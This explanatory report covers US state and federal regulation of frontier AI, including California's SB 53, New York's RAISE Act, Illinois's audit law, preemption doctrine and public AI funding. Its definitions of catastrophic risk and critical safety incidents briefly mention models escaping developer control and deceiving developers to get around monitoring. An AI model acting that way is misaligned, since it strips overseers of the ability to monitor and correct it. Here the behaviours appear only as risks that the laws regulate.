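# State versus Federal Regulation of Frontier AI, and Public Funding of AI Development

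## What are the two disputes, and what powers does each level of government have?

The United States has two disputes over the role of government in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first is about whether the states, the federal government, or both should regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models. It centers on preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. The second is about whether governments should pay for AI research and the computing power it needs, and if so, for which kinds. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating companies that build the most capable models. Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on AI development by the summer of 2026, according to *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis of one such bill by the think tank American Action Forum.

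In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that addresses both disputes. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the bill would displace, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would also authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI models, and give a statutory basis to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which provides researchers with computing power and data. California had already combined the two subjects in Senate Bill 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. The law places duties on developers and sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing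 cluster, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The two subjects also overlap in practice because an office that oversees AI companies needs funding for experts and computers.

### What counts as a frontier model

The state laws cover a small group of models, defined by the amount of computing used to train them, rather than all AI, which would include spam filters. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The total includes any later training by the developer. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need a little under four months.

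All three states use essentially the same definitions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The House draft keeps the 10^26 figure, which came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order used it to decide which models its reporting rules covered, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

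The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of what the model can do, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Under California's statute, the state's Department of Technology must consider early predictability, among other factors, when it recommends each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions. The legislators also acknowledged in the statute that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state might then need further legislation.

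A company's duties depend partly on its revenue. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and has some duties. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under the House draft, a company must have more than $50 million in revenue to be a frontier developer at all. A start-up below that threshold with one very large training run would therefore have duties in California but none of the corresponding federal ones.

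Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which the state laws define narrowly. It is the risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only three ways a model could do this: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Other state laws deal with biased hiring tools, which fall outside this definition.

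### Development and deployment

Development is the work done on a model before release, and deployment is offering or using the model afterward. Under the California law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The House draft treats the developer's work before that point as development: choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

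The line between development and use matters because the federal government has its strongest claim to regulate the first, and states the second. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describe model development as a national market. Developers spend heavily on research and data centers up front and then sell much the same product everywhere, so a single rule saves them a good deal, while customers gain little from local variation. Many uses of AI, such as judging mortgage applications or driving cars, fall in areas where states have traditional advantages as policymakers. The House draft follows this division by leaving state laws on use and deployment in place.

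The division is not clean. The American Action Forum points out that frontier systems keep changing after release, through fine-tuning and updates. The Future of Privacy Forum raises the case of a chatbot law that regulates a product on sale but requires changes to how a company trains or tests the underlying model before release. Federal and state texts also use different terms. Neil Chilson, in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, observes that the House draft covers the development of a *model*, meaning the numerical weights that training produces, while state laws often use "developer" for anyone who builds an AI product. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model is therefore a developer under many state laws but not under the federal draft.

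### Who may regulate what

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, and the states keep the rest. The states' general power to govern, called the police power, covers public health, safety and welfare. A state therefore needs no special grant of authority to pass an AI law, but Congress does, and for AI it will usually be the power to regulate commerce among the states.

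Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, offers a rule of thumb that the case for state regulation is strongest when a problem is local and affects residents' health or safety, while the case for federal regulation is strongest when the matter is interstate commerce or national security. Many subjects fit both descriptions. Bullock's example is airport noise, since aircraft cross state lines but the noise affects local residents. Frontier AI is another, because companies sell the same model in every state and legislators fear harms to public safety. Bullock thinks that frontier development is largely a matter of interstate commerce and that in an ideal world the federal government would do most of the regulating.

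Until Congress overrides state law, though, both governments can regulate the same company, and a state can also regulate companies headquartered elsewhere. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

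When state and federal laws conflict, federal law prevails. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes three ways a federal law can displace a state one.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from regulating airlines' rates, routes or services.

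Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer that Congress left the states no room to regulate it. Even a state law that matches the federal rule is then invalid. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a state crime for foreigners not to carry their federal registration papers, which was already a federal crime.

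Conflict preemption occurs when nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In the same case, the Court struck down a provision that let Arizona police arrest people without a warrant on suspicion of deportable offenses, because it let them act as immigration officers in situations where federal law did not. The test of whether anyone could obey both laws is looser than it sounds, because the Court has found compliance impossible even where a company could have avoided the conflict by not selling the product.

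In each case, judges try to determine what Congress intended, chiefly from the words of the statute. They sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers unless it made that purpose clear. The Supreme Court has applied this presumption unevenly, and since a 2016 decision, most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have stopped applying it to express preemption clauses. A bill's exact wording therefore matters a great deal.

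The wording also determines how much the states may still do. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and overrides only weaker state rules. Federal hazardous waste law, for example, lets states impose stricter requirements, including on where waste sites may go. Ceiling preemption bars states from exceeding the federal rule. Federal pesticide law, for example, forbids states to require anything on a label beyond or different from the federal requirements. The House draft would act as a ceiling on model development, because it would override even state rules stricter than the federal one. A moratorium bans state AI laws for a set number of years and need not put any federal rule in their place. States can also preempt local rules, as the Illinois law does for AI regulation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

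### The offices that recur

Congress can preempt state laws, create agencies and supply money, but it has difficulty passing bills because most need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. By Bullock's count in November 2025, Republicans needed seven Democrats to reach 60.

The Commerce Department writes regulations under powers that Congress gives it, and it administers export controls. In June 2026 it used those controls to bar Anthropic, a leading AI developer, from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The department also houses CAISI, which began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in June 2025. CAISI works on voluntary standards and evaluates models,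 but it cannot compel a developer to do anything. FedScoop reported that Congress has not formally authorized CAISI, so its name, size and survival depend largely on whichever administration is in office. The House draft would have CAISI license independent verification organizations, the outside auditors that check developers' safety practices.

The Justice Department can challenge state laws in court, but only a judge can strike them down. On January 9, 2026, following an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025, the department set up an AI Litigation Task Force. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the task force's job is to contest state AI laws it considers illegal, whether because they interfere with commerce among the states in a way the Constitution forbids, because a federal regulation already overrides them, or for some other reason. The Federal Trade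 Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act against an AI company that misleads its customers, but it has no general power to license models.

The main state officials are the attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, who sue companies that break state law. In Illinois the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency both enforce the frontier law, and private citizens cannot sue under it, as McDermott notes. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents, such as a model theft that leads to injury. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write rules. The House draft would displace state laws on AI development, but state attorneys general could still request incident reports and audits, and could seek court orders against violators.

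### How public money reaches AI

Congress normally spends in two steps. An authorization creates or continues a program and often names a sum that Congress may provide. An appropriation, usually annual, supplies the money, and Congress can appropriate less than the authorized sum or nothing. The House draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 through 2029, but CAISI would receive none of that $300 million until Congress appropriated it. The draft would also let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large frontier developers, which would put less of the cost on taxpayers.

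Grants are the most familiar way to distribute the money. Researchers apply, an agency chooses among them, and the winners do not pay it back. For academic AI research, the agency is often the National Science Foundation (NSF). Under the House draft, NSF's work would include a grant program for institutions outside the top 100 in federal research spending. The draft also includes prize competitions, which pay for results instead of proposals, in fields including chip design and methods for understanding how AI models work.

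A government can also give researchers computing time instead of cash, using machines it buys or borrows. NAIRR does this as a pilot program within the NSF, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The House draft would make NAIRR permanent in law and open it to researchers, institutions, government bodies and small private entities. In the draft's separate program for testing AI systems, the agency arranging access to the national laboratories' resources would have to reimburse the laboratories unless the Commerce secretary waived the charge.

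The remaining channels mostly matter for private companies, and they differ in what they cost the public. Suppose a company plans a data center with $800 million of equipment. A state that exempts the equipment from a 6 percent sales tax gives up $48 million if the company would have built there anyway, though the sum may never appear in a budget as spending. A government that lends the company $48 million is repaid with interest if the project succeeds, so the cost is the risk of default and any discount on the interest rate. A government that buys $48 million of shares gains or loses with the other owners, and may have to regulate a company that it partly owns.

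## How did states come to pass the first US laws on frontier AI?

The state laws on frontier AI grew out of a failed California bill. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. Its first version would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version that September. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then rely much more on disclosure.

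### SB 1047 and the veto

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models above the 10^26 threshold whose training used computing that cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut the model down. A shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

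The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a weapon that the model helped create and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance.

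California's attorney general could have sued violators for damages and penalties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for each later one. A company that published all its safety plans could still have lost in court if the plans were careless.

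Supporters said developers already owed the public reasonable care under existing law. Critics thought the standard was too vague for a general-purpose technology, because a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a model. Wiener had made some concessions in August 2024, when he changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and dropped the penalty of perjury and a proposed new regulatory division.

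The bill split the industry and the research community. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The Assembly still passed it by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day.

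Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to its use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. But he remained open to state regulation, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

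The objection about size probably doesn't fully explain the veto. The law that Newsom signed a year later keeps the same computing threshold but requires much less of the companies it covers, which suggests that the duties mattered more than the threshold. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying, though its publisher, the Center for AI Safety, had sponsored SB 1047 and was not neutral. Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments from industry are unenforceable, and that the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

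### The working group and the turn to transparency

Newsom asked three people to study what California should do instead: Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who led the Carnegie Endowment. Their group released a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June.

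*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) started from a problem that an international panel of AI experts had described. If governments act before they have good evidence, their rules may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for it, they may be too late to prevent harm. Bommasani and colleagues recommended policies that would produce the evidence. They wanted developers to publish information about their safety practices and tests, the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who evaluate models, and someone to collect reports of harmful incidents after release. The report did not endorse any bill, and none of its eight principles called for a new liability rule.

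Bommasani and colleagues drew partly on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which deprived consumers of information and ended in expensive litigation, and oil companies knew more about the risks of climate change than they disclosed. Bommasani and colleagues argued that a government that relies on a company's own account of a danger needs some way to check it, an approach they called "trust but verify". They did not claim that AI companies had the same motives as tobacco and oil companies.

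The report also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on one test. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. California's legislators therefore had more reason to worry in 2025 than in 2024, yet they passed a weaker bill, partly because experts still disagreed widely. Some expected disaster within months and others within decades. A disclosure law is easier to defend when experts disagree like this, because it is useful whoever turns out to be right.

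### How SB 53 passed

Wiener introduced Senate Bill 53 in January 2025. An early version protected whistleblowers and included plans for CalCompute, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. In July, after the final report, Wiener added the disclosure and incident-reporting rules that are now the core of the law. *What They Are Saying*, published by his office, stressed that the bill imposed no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. The attorney general could punish a company for breaking the disclosure rules, but the bill did not create a way to sue the company for releasing a dangerous model.

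Disclosure may still affect liability indirectly. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that judges and juries could use published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry. A company that did much less than its competitors might then have trouble defending itself under ordinary negligence law.

The bill was at its strongest in July. Amendments in late August and early September then cut it back, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes, which it says were meant to address opponents' concerns:

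- Independent audits, which would have started in 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- Some kinds of safety incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

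Because of the last change, a company has to report a theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury. The July draft would have required a report if the theft could lead to safety risks. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press (*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*) that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. A report made after someone is hurt may come too late to help. One amendment made the bill stricter by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, after the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had questioned the higher figure.

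It is mostly unknown who asked for each cut. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer. His spokesman told the newspaper that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener negotiated with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Dropping the audits was the clearest departure from the working group's advice, because it left the state relying on developers' accounts with few ways to verify them.

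Industry resistance was milder than in 2024. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, saying that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington reached a consensus. Lima-Strong reported that Meta called the law a positive step and OpenAI said it was pleased with it, although neither had openly championed the bill. Several trade groups still urged a veto. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the law regulates how companies develop AI, which might drive start-ups out of the market, and called on the federal government to take the lead.

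The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the amended version by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California presented the law as a response to the working group's recommendations and a way to fill the gap Congress had left.

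### New York's RAISE Act

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on June 12, 2025, three months before California's final votes. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it. The legislature's version kept more of SB 1047's approach. It barred companies from releasing unsafe models, set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenses, and let state officials read most of what a company had redacted from its published safety plan.

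Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the RAISE Act. New York governors can sign a bill on the condition that legislators later change it through a chapter amendment (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Hochul used this power to seek a complete rewrite. Her opening offer copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), and the talks stalled at first. In her approval message, Hochul said that the legislature's bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025).

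The sponsors lost two important provisions: a ban on releasing unsafe models and a test that would have used computing costs to decide which companies the law covers. The final deal uses revenue instead, as California does. City & State points out that this change can leave out developers the original test would have covered, because many spend millions or billions of dollars of investors' money before they earn much, and some Chinese developers also have lower revenue.

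The legislators won some things back. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must report once they reasonably believe one has occurred. Their safety plans must describe in detail how they "handle" risks, where Hochul's proposal had said "approach". The state would also get a new AI oversight office. Bores said the result showed that SB 53 was a first step, not the ceiling some in the industry had wanted.

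Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that this was a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. She signed largely the legislature's version, and the agreed changes came in a separate bill. Legislators introduced that bill on January 6, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and it became law later that year. Descriptions of the act from 2025 therefore often cover rules that never took effect. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the date the act is expected to take effect.

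### Illinois brings back the audits

Illinois legislators began with the California and New York laws and added annual independent audits, which California had dropped a year earlier when they seemed too contentious. Their bill, Senate Bill 315, passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

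OpenAI's position had changed considerably since it opposed SB 1047. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was still well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a de facto national direction if they kept their laws aligned. This makes sense for a large company because three similar laws cost less to follow than three different ones, and may make a stricter fourth one less likely. TechNet was less willing to accept the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told legislators in May that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards.

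Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, raised a different limitation. Under the law, auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, and a company could follow a poor framework perfectly and still release a risky model. SB 1047's reasonable-care standard would have addressed that problem, but none of the three state laws includes that standard.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. At the signing, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but were unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. StateScoop's *Illinois governor signs AI safety law requiring audits of frontier models* quotes a press release in which he said states have a responsibility to protect people while the federal government is unwilling to step in. He also denied wanting to hold back the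 industry, and JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* quotes his phrase "innovation with security".

Illinois legislators estimated that the three states have about 20 percent of the US population but 40 percent of the country's AI market. Few developers could give up that much of the market. California returned to audits on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, which outline a framework for independent auditing of AI systems.

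### Other state AI laws and bills

Frontier laws are a tiny share of state AI legislation. Bommasani and colleagues note that legislators across a large majority of states introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024. By July 2025, legislators in all 50 states had introduced AI bills for that year, and 38 states had adopted or enacted about 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most of these measures deal with particular uses of AI, and many apply to companies that have never trained a model.

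The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies to AI systems of any size. It forbids people to develop or deploy a system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. This focus on intent makes it very different from SB 53, which mainly addresses disasters that developers don't intend. Other state laws address chatbot safety, such as California's 2025 Senate Bill 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Utah's 2024 law requires companies to disclose in some situations that a customer is dealing with AI. Colorado's 2024 AI Act targets discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

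Not every state frontier bill has become law. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed House Bill 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The White House told legislators in February 2026 that it opposed the bill, which did not pass. In Michigan, Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced House Bill 4668 in June 2025. It would require safety protocols and annual outside audits, but it was not yet law when Illinois became the first state to require such audits.

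## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require?

The three laws require large frontier developers to write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents to the state. None of the states approves models before release. California's Senate Bill 53 is in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act begin to apply in 2027.

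The table compares the main duties. It follows the law firm comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and a similar one by Wilson Sonsini.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
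| Transparency report at release | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Office that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
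| Summaries of risk from internal use | Quarterly | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

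Some published summaries disagree about New York's law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) gives it a threshold of 100 casualties and a test based on $100 million of computing costs. Those figures match the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated her changes.

### Frameworks and transparency reports

A frontier AI framework explains how a company decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does if so. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the topics that Illinois requires a framework to cover, which are close to California's. The company must describe its thresholds for deciding whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses outside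 evaluators, protects unreleased model weights from theft, and plans to respond to critical safety incidents.

Each company chooses the thresholds in its own framework, and no state names a level of danger at which a model must stay off the market. But a large developer that violates its own framework breaks the law. The company must review the framework every year. It may loosen its rules, but it must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

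A developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, either before or when it releases the model. The report's basic contents are the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A system card, the technical report many companies already publish with a new model, is enough if it includes these items.

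Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Illinois also requires these summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare companies. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois requires them to describe what they redacted and why, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

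All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, unless they were made in good faith. This ban matters because the states otherwise rely heavily on what companies choose to write.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Morrison Foerster sets out the four kinds in the Illinois act:

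- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

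Only the last kind can cover a near miss.

The deadlines also start at different points. Illinois and New York count from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California counts from when the developer discovers it, which leaves more time to investigate before the deadline starts to run. An Illinois report can be short, but it must give the date, a plain description of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

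Each quarter, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of frontier models. The summaries will not be public, but they give regulators some information about models that the public cannot yet use. From 2029, the Illinois agency must publish an annual report that anonymizes and combines information about the incidents it reviews.

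California and Illinois bar companies from retaliating against a covered employee who discloses a violation of the state's act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Wilson Sonsini describes the Illinois rules as matching California's and mentions no New York equivalent. Connecticut has copied the California protections into its own law, without the rest of SB 53, and its ban on retaliation took effect on October 1, 2026.

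A "covered employee" is someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of the workforce. A salesperson who overhears that the company has skipped a safety test would have to look to other laws for protection. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation themselves and recover their attorney's fees. This is the main exception to the attorney general's control over enforcement.

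All three states also let developers meet some requirements by following federal standards. In California and New York, a developer can satisfy the incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent. Illinois extends this option to risk mitigation and audits. A company that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard violates the Illinois act.

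### Registration and audits in Illinois

From January 1, 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement in Illinois that lists the company's name, owners, Illinois addresses and contacts, but includes little about its models. Large developers also share the agency's administrative costs, and those that fail to file or pay can owe $1,000 a day.

The audits are the larger addition. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied, and reports any material deviations and the state of the company's internal controls. Latham & Watkins and Levi et al. describe the audit as covering compliance with the act in general, while Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini describe it more narrowly, as covering the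 act's framework requirements.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The company keeps the full report but, within 30 days of receiving it, must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state.

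The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars either one from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result. Critics say this still rewards lenient auditors, because an auditor who writes a harsh report this year may not get the contract next year. The small market makes the problem worse. Few companies have both a frontier model and $500 million in revenue, so an audit firm that loses one client could lose a large share of its business in this field.

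Some features of the law counteract the auditors' conflict of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report, and a firm that approves a company shortly before a disaster would suffer for it. Latham & Watkins also expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience. Good auditors could then turn down difficult clients, but the state might also be tempted to accept weak auditors. Illinois could have removed much of the conflict by having its agency choose the auditors and bill the developers for them, as it already bills developers for its own costs.

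### What a developer must do when someone steals a model

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large developer discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its best model. The company has no evidence that anyone has been harmed. All three laws are in force by then, except for the Illinois rules on frameworks and audits.

The company probably does not have to report the theft to any of the three states as a critical safety incident, because as far as it knows, the theft has not killed or injured anyone. The 24-hour rule may not require a report either, because in California it applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. The company could look for the thieves without disclosing the theft.

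Now suppose that at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 10, the company learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital's computers, and that a patient died as a result. The theft has become a critical safety incident, and the deadlines are as follows:

| Deadline | Whom the developer must tell |
|---|---|
| Thursday, March 11, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority, if more people are in imminent danger |
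| Saturday, March 13, 9 a.m. | New York's AI office; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Thursday, March 25 | California's Office of Emergency Services |

If the company missed every deadline, each state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or $3 million in total. If it had violated the New York and Illinois laws before, the total could reach $7 million. Those sums are 0.6 and 1.4 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the smallest that counts as large. The leading developers earn many times more, so the fines alone are unlikely to change their behavior, though a public lawsuit over a concealed theft might.

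The company's framework has to describe how it protects unreleased weights. If the intruders got in because the company had ignored its own security rules, California and New York could also penalize that failure before anyone dies, as could Illinois from 2028. But the states might never find out. An employee who handles these risks could tell them, and in California and Illinois the company could not lawfully punish that employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger.

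### How companies have complied so far

Only California has a record of compliance, because the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. The leading developers had already written safety policies that they could drop at will, and California's SB 53 turned those promises into legal duties. Anthropic published its SB 53 framework in December 2025. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers by capability.

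Other documents are much less demanding. Critics often cite xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, which predates the law, accepted a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. This threshold is a poor safeguard, but SB 53 requires companies to describe their thresholds without specifying how strict they must be.

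California's attorney general can therefore sue over a thin framework only if the company has left out a required topic, does not follow what it wrote, or makes misleading claims about its compliance. He cannot use SB 53 to make the company adopt a better threshold. New York may be able to do somewhat more because its law has stricter wording and the state has the power to write rules. The Illinois audits will not help with a weak framework, since the auditors check compliance, not the framework's quality.

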